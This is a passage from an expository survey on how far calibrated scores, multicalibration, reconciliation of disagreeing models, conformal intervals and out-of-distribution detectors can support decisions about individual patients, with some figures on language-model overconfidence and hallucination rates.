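Calibration also does not show whether a score rests on a shortcut. Suppose the 200 patients to whom Model B gives 0.8 are exactly those scanned on the portable machine, and the model ignores everything else in the image. Its ECE is still 0, its AUROC 0.875 and its Brier score 0.07, the same as for a model that detects signs of the disease and sorts the patients equally well. The two models would differ if the hospital began to use the portable machine for everyone, because Model B would then give all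 1,000 patients 0.8 although only 200 were ill.

A defender of the threshold rule can accept all this, since the rule is only meant to make the best use of the score alone. A hospital setting a policy for thousands of patients may have little other information. But a surgeon who has examined her patient usually knows things that were not in the model's input, and the rule gives her no way to combine them with the score of 0.8.

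### How well calibrated language models are

The threshold rule assumes that the score is calibrated, but language models' scores often are not. For these models, calibration usually concerns whether the answer is correct.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. A base model only continues text, and instruction tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.13. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.03. How much calibration worsened varied widely by model. The two changes together raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.06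 to 0.42 for the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer in either the model's reply or the user's message and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they measured it. Who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so at least one of the two confidences must be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

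The researchers presented each question's four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked for its confidence in each. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but the average total was between about 200% and 315%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because three of the four answers were wrong and the model might never have chosen them. Still, they found differences in the same direction on mathematical problems and on questions without listed options. They suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence, which improved calibration without retraining.

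Better calibration would not fix Model A's weakness. In January 2026, Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence measures on 11 language models, including GPT-4o and open models from four other families. Besides the usual metrics, they checked sensitivity, which is how much the confidence changes when the model gives an answer with a different meaning, scored from 0 to 1. One measure used the activations at the end of the question to estimate whether the model would answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it did well on calibration (ECE of 0.08) and discrimination (AUROC of 0.82), but its sensitivity was 0.00.

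That result follows from the measure's use of only the question. Two contradictory answers to the same question get the same confidence, although at most one can be right. The measure can still achieve a good AUROC by giving high confidence to easy questions and low confidence to hard ones. A doctor who has one answer to one question needs to know whether that answer is right, but from this measure she can learn only how well the model does on questions of that kind. Measures that use activations from the end of the answer were more sensitive but often less well calibrated, and no method was best on every test.

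Many current language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A confidence stated before that reasoning can only reflect the model's chance of solving the question, while one stated afterwards can also reflect the particular answer. In *CALIBER*, published in June, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to state both. They had each model attempt the same question several times and rewarded it when the first confidence was close to its average success rate and the second was close to 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

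On mathematical problems, the smaller model's second confidence had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.81. A version trained only to give correct answers had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its confidence was too high and useless for finding its errors. The larger model produced a real example of Model A with a simplified version of an earlier method, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE was 0.023 and its AUROC was 0.508. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.828 would have produced a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172, or 0.142. Its actual score was 0.143. With the new method, its ECE was almost the same, at 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.797.

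The second confidence changed only slightly in response to the answer. On three sets of questions unlike the training problems, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after reasoning that led to a correct answer and fell by 4 after reasoning that led to a wrong one. Calibration was also worse on some of these questions. The model's ECE was 0.30 on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, only 5% of which it answered correctly.

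### Guessing and declining to answer

These studies mostly used models that are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. For the leading models, there are related figures on how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, describes its AA-Omniscience test in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The test has 3,000 factual questions, and a model can answer or decline each one. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

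| Model | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves 420 out of every 1,000. At a rate of 11%, it answered about 46 of those 420 wrongly and declined the rest, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. The rate can also differ between models that answer the same share of questions correctly. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both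 answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. A low rate does not prove that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The hallucination rate differs from calibration because it is calculated without probabilities. A model that answers every question, gets 30% right, and attaches a confidence of 0.3 to every answer has a hallucination rate of 100%. Yet it is perfectly calibrated, and a user who reads the 0.3 will know not to rely on the answers. Another model might decline nearly all the questions it would get wrong, but attach 99% confidence to answers that are right 93% of the time. Its hallucination rate would be low, but it would still be overconfident.

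Declining to answer is a decision, so the threshold formula applies to it too, with c_FP as the harm of a wrong answer and c_FN as the harm of withholding a right one. Many tests give both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero. This makes both c_FP and the threshold zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such scoring as one cause of overconfidence and argues that developers should make calibration a main target of both testing and training. If a wrong answer would harm a doctor's patient nine times as much as withholding a right one, the doctor should accept only answers with a confidence above 0.9. She can apply that threshold herself only if the model gives her a calibrated confidence with each answer.

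## Why a calibrated score does not settle the individual case

Model B gives 200 patients a score of 0.8, and 160 of them are ill, so the score is calibrated. Suppose 50 of the 200 have a metal implant, which distorts their scans. Only 20 of these 50 (40%) are ill, compared with 140 of the other 150 (93%).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for operating is 0.5. A surgeon who follows the calibrated score of 0.8 therefore operates on all 50 patients with implants, which is the wrong decision for this group because 30 of them are healthy.

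The model's input does not include whether a patient has an implant, but the surgeon can find this in the patient's notes. A hospital that has these figures should add implants to the input, or at least warn its surgeons. That would fix this problem, but a surgeon would still not know whether some other missing fact about her patient matters just as much.

### The reference class problem

Suppose her patient has an implant and is 35. Ten of the 50 patients with implants are under 40, and eight of those ten are ill. The share of ill patients is 80% among everyone with his score, 40% among those who also have an implant, and 80% among those who have an implant and are under 40. Whether the surgeon should operate depends on which group she compares him with.

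The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the resulting difficulty the problem of the reference class. A person's probability seems to depend on which group they are compared with, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group is right. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises in some form for every major interpretation of probability, so nobody can avoid it by defining probability differently.

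Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, and it explains why the surgeon should prefer 40% to the original 80%, but narrower groups contain fewer people, so their rates are less certain. If eight out of ten patients are ill, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes rates on both sides of the threshold. Even for 20 out of 50, the interval runs from about 26% to 55%.

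Sometimes there is no narrowest class to choose. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is the share of his other exams he has failed. Another is the share of other students who have failed statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither group contains the other. A good estimate would have to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, and Dawid notes that how to do this is far from obvious.

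### Looking for an individual risk

Dawid, a statistician, surveys what people could mean by the risk to one person, such as the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual method starts from a group. An insurer records a few facts about Sam, such as his age and whether he smokes, finds other people who match him, and takes their death rate as his risk. The insurer can call this Sam's own risk only if it believes either that these facts are all the relevant ones or that it knows nothing else that sets Sam apart, and neither belief is realistic.

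Dawid calls the value that the rate might settle on as the insurer matched people on more and more facts the "deep" risk, and sees little evidence that it exists. The matching group shrinks with every added fact until only Sam is left. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air might predict the result, and the probability would become 0 or 1.

Dawid then tries to start with the individual. A weather forecaster announces a probability of rain each evening, using any method she likes, and others check her forecasts against what happens. Suppose it rains on all the odd-numbered days and only on those days. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated over the whole year but not over the odd-numbered days alone. The strictest version of this test checks calibration on every group of days that someone could have selected using the information the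 forecaster had at the time. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must become practically identical in the long run.

This comes close to an objective individual risk, since the group frequencies almost determine the individual forecasts. But the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many cases. A forecaster could change her probabilities for any finite number of days and still pass, so the theorem does not determine the right probability for any single day. Also, no general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass.

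The right forecasts also depend on the information used. A probability of 0.8 is valid for a surgeon who knows only the model's score, and 0.4 is valid for one who also knows about the implant. The two are consistent because the more detailed probabilities, 0.4 for 50 patients and 0.93 for 150, average to 0.8. Dawid recommends using the more detailed information when available, but warns that the more detail a forecaster uses, the harder it is to keep the forecasts valid. In his view, there are no objective individual risks for a forecast to match, and a forecaster can earn some confidence only by doing well on tests over many cases.

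### Hu's argument

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the reference class problem to calibrated scores. She writes about fairness when courts and lenders use risk scores on people of different races, ages and sexes. Many writers on fairness favour calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that among people who score 0.8, 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people have the predicted outcome. Hu argues against a reason they often give for valuing it, that a score then means the same thing whoever receives it.

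1. A score shows what to believe about one person only if it matches the frequency in the right reference class for that person.
2. Every person belongs to many groups, and people with the same score can have the outcome at different rates in different groups.
3. Calibration within a few groups, such as races, therefore settles what a person's score means only if one of those groups is the right reference class. The writers who appeal to calibration assume this without arguing for it.
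4. Calibration within every group would make it unnecessary to find the right one, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. If a predictor makes errors, one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the scores will not match the frequency in that group.
5. So the calibration of an imperfect predictor does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for different people.

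In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 out of 10. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people who score 8, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white women aged 20. Knowing that the algorithm is calibrated by race does not help a judge choose among these figures. Hu adds that a judge who somehow knew the right reference class for Emily could look up the frequency there and would not need calibration.

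Model B is an example of the fourth step. Forty of the patients who score 0.8 are healthy. Among those 40, the share of ill patients is zero rather than 0.8, so the model is badly miscalibrated for that group.

One could reply that nobody could have picked out those 40 patients before the diagnosis. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) illustrate this point with a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight of them, and the mayor complains that the forecasts for the two sunny days were too high and kept tourists away. The complaint is unreasonable because the sunny days looked just like the others in advance.

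The reply rebuts the fourth step. A group that nobody can recognise until the outcome is known cannot serve as a reference class for a decision, so a model's failure in such a group is no reason to distrust it. But the surgeon can recognise a patient with an implant before she operates, so the first three steps still apply to that patient. She needs the model to be calibrated within groups that someone could recognise before the decision. An imperfect model can be calibrated in this way, and a hospital can test for it, at least in large groups.

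### Calibration in many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a requirement called multicalibration. The builders of a model choose a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the model must be approximately calibrated within each one. For every group S in the collection and every score v,

|P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v, X in S) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The definition allows exceptions for scores that very few members of a group receive.

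Their motivating example is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying, equal to the community's average. The scores are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. If a rule based on the lender's records can identify those members, and the collection includes the group that rule defines, a multicalibrated model must give them accurate scores on average.

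To build such a model, an algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a score where the predictions differ from the observed rate by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the difference and looks again. With Model B, it would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.4 for the 50 patients with implants and raise it to 0.93 for the other 150. These changes reduce the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.059. Every such correction reduces the Brier score, so multicalibration does not reduce accuracy. The process must end because the Brier score cannot fall below zero.

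Multicalibration can cover a huge number of groups because the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles that part of the requirement. Covering small groups takes many more records, and the guarantee applies only to groups that make up at least some minimum share of the population. A patient with a rare combination of conditions may not belong to any group that is large enough. The records must also contain the facts that define the groups, so multicalibration cannot help patients with implants if the implants were not recorded.

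Hu grants that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate. She denies that it makes scores mean the same thing for everyone, because the collection of groups would have to include the right reference class for every person. Her objection is correct, but a surgeon may not need scores to mean the same thing for everyone. If the model is calibrated in every large group the surgeon knows her patient belongs to, that deals with the kind of error the implant caused, though she still has only an average over each group.

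### Two calibrated models and one patient

Two models can perform similarly on the same tests and still give different predictions for the same patient. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet the two predictions were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of the patients, and between 10 and 20 points apart for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they had only three in common.

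Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use such models to assess the performance of their intensive care units, but should not use them to decide how to treat individual patients. Stern mentions similar disagreements between models for heart attacks, heart surgery and breast cancer. In one study of breast cancer risk, the researchers suggested that it might be best to tell women both estimates.

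Two calibrated models can disagree. Suppose, for example, that patients fall into four groups of equal size, according to whether a blood test is positive and whether they have had a certain treatment before. The "blood model" uses only the test result, and the "history model" uses only the treatment history.

| Patients | Share ill | Blood model | History model | Both models after reconciliation |
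|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, treated before | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Positive test, never treated | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Negative test, treated before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Negative test, never treated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For instance, half of all patients test positive, the blood model gives each of them a score of 0.7, and 70% of them are ill. The models also have the same AUROC, 0.70, and the same Brier score, 0.21. But for a patient who tests positive and has been treated before, the blood model gives 0.7 and the history model gives 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, a surgeon would operate if she used the blood model and wait if she used the history model, and she would have no reason to prefer either model on the usual measures.

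### Reconciling the models

The last column of the table comes from a five-step procedure that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) present in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They noticed that when two models disagree about many patients, those patients form a reference class on which anyone can test both models.

1. Find all the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount ε, such as 0.1.
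2. Divide them into those for whom the blood model gives the higher prediction and those for whom the history model does.
3. In each of these two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the share of patients who are actually ill. The models' averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Choose the largest error, taking the size of the group into account, and shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the amount of the error.
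5. Repeat until the models disagree about less than a chosen share α of patients, such as 5%.

In the example, the blood model predicts 0.7 for patients with a positive test who have been treated before, and the other model predicts 0.3. Half of these patients are ill, so both predictions are off by 0.2. Lowering the blood model's prediction to 0.5 reduces its Brier score by the group's share of patients times the square of the shift, which is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. After three more corrections of the same size, both models predict 0.5 for both disputed groups, and each model's Brier score has fallen from 0.21 to 0.19.

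With four groups, a hospital could have made a table of the share of ill patients in each. When a model uses hundreds of facts about each patient, hardly any two patients match, so no such table is possible. The procedure still works because the models can disagree about a large group of patients even if no two patients in it are alike. Roth and colleagues prove that each correction reduces one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16, which limits the number of corrections. The number of records required depends on how closely the models must agree, not on how complicated they are. None of these records can come from either model's training data.

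A hospital with enough new records therefore does not have to choose arbitrarily between two equally accurate models that disagree about many patients. It can replace both with better models that nearly always agree. This answers the problem that Lemeshow and colleagues found.

The procedure guarantees that the models agree, but Roth and colleagues stress that they can agree and still be wrong. After reconciliation, both models in the example still give 0.7 to patients with a positive test who have never been treated, although 90% of these patients are ill. The models never disagreed about this group, so the procedure never checked its scores. A model that gave every group its true rate would have a Brier score of 0.17. If someone proposed such a model, the hospital could reconcile the old models with it and correct the error, but until then their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

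Roth and colleagues also consider a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about his true probability. But so few people are in his position that a hospital or a court could send such cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This is useful advice for a surgeon, because a large disagreement between two good models is a warning about a particular patient that neither score gives on its own.

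### Intervals with a guarantee

Some methods give a range of outcomes instead of a single number, with a guaranteed chance that the range contains the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will probably lower his blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. This range is a prediction interval, and it covers the patient if his result falls inside it.

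The most popular way to make such intervals is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the builder trains a model on half of the records, applies it to the other half, called the calibration set, and lists the size of each error. Suppose the calibration set has 99 patients and the doctor wants 95% coverage. The builder sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 6 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg.

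This works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, provided he comes from the same population as the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. Under that condition, the result holds for any disease and any model, although a poor model makes larger errors and so gives wider intervals. For a diagnosis, the method gives a set of answers instead of a range. The set might contain only "disease", but if it contains both "disease" and "no disease", it does not help the surgeon.

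The guarantee is an average over patients:

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 0.95

Here C(X) is the interval for a patient with features X, and Y is the patient's outcome. Someone facing a decision about one patient would rather have the same guarantee for patients with exactly his features x, whatever they are:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.95 for every x

Barber and colleagues point out that intervals with 95% average coverage might never be right for patients under 25. If those patients make up 5% of the total, the intervals could miss all of them and still satisfy the guarantee by covering everyone else. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) repeats a warning that coverage can be especially poor for outlying groups, which are often the groups of most concern.

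The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) notes that a hospital that draws an unlucky calibration set may get poor coverage for all its patients. The paper recommends a less well-known guarantee that accounts for the particular set used.

### Why case-by-case coverage is out of reach

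Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every x without assumptions about the population. Any method that gives this guarantee without such assumptions must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every x that patients do not share exactly.

The rough argument starts with a patient with features x and an imaginary second population, identical to the real one except that everyone extremely close to x responds to the drug in some bizarre way. If the region around x is small enough, the hospital's records will almost certainly include nobody from it, so they will look the same for either population. A method that guarantees 95% coverage near x in both populations must therefore usually include the bizarre response in its interval for x. The same argument applies to every other possible response, so the interval has to include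 practically all of them.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage easily meet it. They miss only 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fell in one group containing 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. However, such intervals are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

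The weaker guarantee fails for much the same reason that no imperfect model is calibrated in every group, which is that "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common. The guarantee is achievable if it covers only groups chosen in advance. For example, a hospital could rank the calibration errors of patients with implants separately and give those patients their own intervals, with 95% coverage on average among them. It would need at least 19 patients with implants in the calibration set, because with fewer the required place in the ranking does not exist and the interval is infinite.

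### What further assumptions buy

The bizarre population is possible only because the method assumes nothing about how patients resemble one another. Statisticians often assume smoothness, meaning that patients with nearly the same features have nearly the same spread of outcomes. The records of similar patients then provide evidence about this one, and coverage at each x approaches the target as the number of records grows. For a finite number of records, *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) bounds how far coverage near a given patient can fall short of the target. The bound holds with high probability under a smoothness condition and some technical assumptions.

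Smoothness is plausible for features such as age or blood pressure. But even perfect coverage at x accounts only for recorded features. If the records omit implants, the interval for a patient with an implant still depends on an average over patients with and without one.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) offers a partial guarantee without such assumptions. Its method lets the miss rate vary from patient to patient and limits its overall size. In one version, they take the miss rate among people similar to each patient, square it, average the squares over all patients and take the square root. Squaring makes the result larger when misses are concentrated among a few patients. If the miss rate is 5% for everyone, the result is 0.05. If it is 100% for one patient in 20 and zero for the rest, the average is still 5%, but the result is 0.22. The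 method keeps this result below a chosen level for any population and any number of records.

Suppose the chosen level is 0.05. Then at most 1% of patients belong to a neighbourhood with a miss rate of 50% or more, compared with up to 10% under ordinary 95% average coverage. This is a considerable improvement for patients in general, but a surgeon cannot tell from the guarantee whether her patient belongs to one of those neighbourhoods.

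## What out-of-distribution detection adds

Calibration, multicalibration and conformal intervals all depend on the next patient coming from the same population as the patients in the records. If that stops being true, a model's score of 0.8 can stop meaning 80%. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and they call an input from a different source or population than the training data an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An OOD detector is a program meant to recognise these inputs and warn the user before she acts on the model's answer.

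### How calibration fails in a new population

Model B gave a score of 0.8 to 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Suppose a screening clinic adopts it, and only 100 of its 2,000 visitors are ill. If those percentages hold there, 80 ill visitors and 95 healthy ones score 0.8, so only 46% of the people with that score are ill. The model separates ill from healthy people as well as before, but its scores are now too high because the disease is rarer.

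Calibration can also fail because the inputs look different from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, with blur, noise and similar damage at five strengths. On photographs in ten classes, the median ECE over these versions was 0.127 for an ordinary network and 0.049 after temperature scaling. In the worst quarter of the versions, even the rescaled network had an ECE of at least 0.180. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, had the lowest ECE, with a median of 0.037 and at least 0.110 in its worst quarter. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made calibration on shifted inputs slightly worse.

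Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image networks broke this pattern. The networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and as distortion increased, their calibration error fell along with their accuracy. Distortion usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which here cancelled part of the underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand with temperature scaling could therefore make calibration worse, and it raised one network's ECE by 0.034 under the heaviest distortion. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, the pattern returned, and calibration error rose with classification error. They suspect that the robustness on photographs came from earlier training on vast numbers of similar pictures, which a hospital rarely has.

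Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real shifts, including X-rays and mammograms from other scanners. Starting from a large pretrained network and using ensembles both helped, but methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. Temperature scaling is limited because engineers fit its one number to the data they have. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that fitting it on clear satellite images left one model's ECE under heavy cloud practically unchanged, at 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without.

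A hospital can fix much of this by collecting outcomes from its own patients and recalibrating. Until then, or if only a few patients are unusual, it needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the same labels apply. A scan from a new machine may be grainier, but the patient still either has the disease or does not. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. If a model sorts chest scans into pneumonia, tumour and healthy, and a patient has tuberculosis, every answer the model can give is wrong. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that the model still makes a prediction, so it fails without any signal to the user.

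The two shifts call for different responses. A doctor would want the model to read the grainy scan correctly but decline to read the tuberculosis scan. Engineers build image networks whose answers stay the same when an object moves or the picture is noisy, so a network that succeeds gives little sign that the picture has changed.

### Two ways to detect an unfamiliar input

The simplest detector uses only the model's output. It relies on networks' tendency to be less confident about classes they have never seen.

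1. Run the input through the model and compute the softmax probabilities.
2. Take the largest one, called the maximum softmax probability.
3. Flag the input if this number is below a threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

If the model gives the tuberculosis scan 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.35 for tumour and 0.20 for healthy, the maximum softmax probability is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.6 would flag the scan. If the model gives it 0.97 for pneumonia, the scan passes, because the score measures how clearly the model favours one of the classes it has.

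Another family of detectors uses the activations in the layer just before the raw scores. The best-known one measures the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the activations normally vary.

1. Record these activations for all the training inputs.
2. For each class c, compute the average activations μ_c. Also compute Σ, a table of how much the activations vary and how they vary together.
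3. For a new input with activations f, compute the squared distance to each class average, d_c² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances, and flag the input if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently around an average of zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that is 2 away from the average on only the first activation has a squared distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is ordinary, while an input that is 2 away on only the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.5² = 16, which is very unusual. This distance shows whether an input produces activations far from those seen in training.

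### The wrong questions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that users want to know whether the input came from a different population, and that neither score measures this.

Uncertainty about the label is poor evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because a model can be unsure about familiar inputs too. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Scores based on uncertainty barely distinguished these photographs from photographs of unseen classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three collections of unfamiliar images, a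 maximum-softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

Detectors that use distances between activations fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs as airplanes, cats or trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish the two.

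To find out whether a more sophisticated detector could do better, the researchers trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on the activations of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on further images of both kinds. A real detector has no labeled unfamiliar images to learn from. They reason that if the oracle fails too, the activations do not contain the necessary information, so they call the remaining error irreducible. On a difficult collection of unseen classes, this error was still over 5% for the largest network tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since the oracle could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups and a curved one might separate them better.

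Much of the remaining error arose because the detector mixed the useful information that the activations often contained with a great deal that was irrelevant. Keeping only the most useful directions for a particular collection of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

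Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine output scores with distances | Helped with pictures of textures, but brought no consistent gain elsewhere |
| Train the model to be unsure about a varied set of other images | Improved detection on most collections, but cut accuracy under covariate shift by over 10% |
| Add an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", the model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice |
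| Measure uncertainty about the model's own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew |
| Use larger models and more data | Errors shrank, but slowly |
| Model how probable each input is | A better fit to familiar data often meant worse detection |

The last remedy can mislead, although it sounds the most principled, because a rare input is not necessarily unfamiliar. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies would rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat.

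The result about parameter uncertainty is less decisive than the others. Enough familiar data would remove all uncertainty about the parameters, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This argument is correct with unlimited data, but the demonstration used three classes and only the last layer of a network. Ensembles are a common way to measure this uncertainty, and in experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles performed better than other methods on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text. Ensembles may well be useful in practice even if they don't solve the problem.

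### Replies and newer tests

Some reported failures of detectors are errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar but did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.326. The model had seen memos in training, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After the model was retrained without memos, the AUROC was 0.911.

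Balachandran nevertheless agrees with Li and colleagues that there is a gap between detectors and an oracle, meaning a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In 19 corrected tests on images, text and documents, the oracle had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors trained without such examples usually did worse. The gap was only 0.001 when a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to reject pictures of house numbers. It was between 0.02 and 0.10 for most unfamiliar classes that resembled the training classes, and 0.29 in the hardest test, on messages about Macintosh hardware. Detectors therefore do best on inputs that a person would also find obviously wrong, such as a scan of the wrong organ, and less well where a surgeon could use help, such as with a rare disease that looks like a common one.

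A September 2026 test shows that such cases remain hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images that ImageNet's makers mislabelled and that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". For each collection of unfamiliar images, the researchers paired a strong classifier with the best of 21 detectors, setting thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images. On 11 older collections, the best detector wrongly accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of unfamiliar images. On the new one, it accepted 65.0%, and every combination of model and detector they tried accepted at least 51%.

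They then gave models that compare images with words a list of the names of the unseen classes. With this list, the best model let through only 6.0%. Its activations evidently contained enough information, but the method had lacked the names of the classes to check for. With a language model's list of about 19,600 plausible lookalikes instead, about 51% still got through, compared with 72% with no list. A hospital could try the same approach by listing diseases that resemble the ones its model was trained to recognize.

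### Unfamiliar inputs for language models

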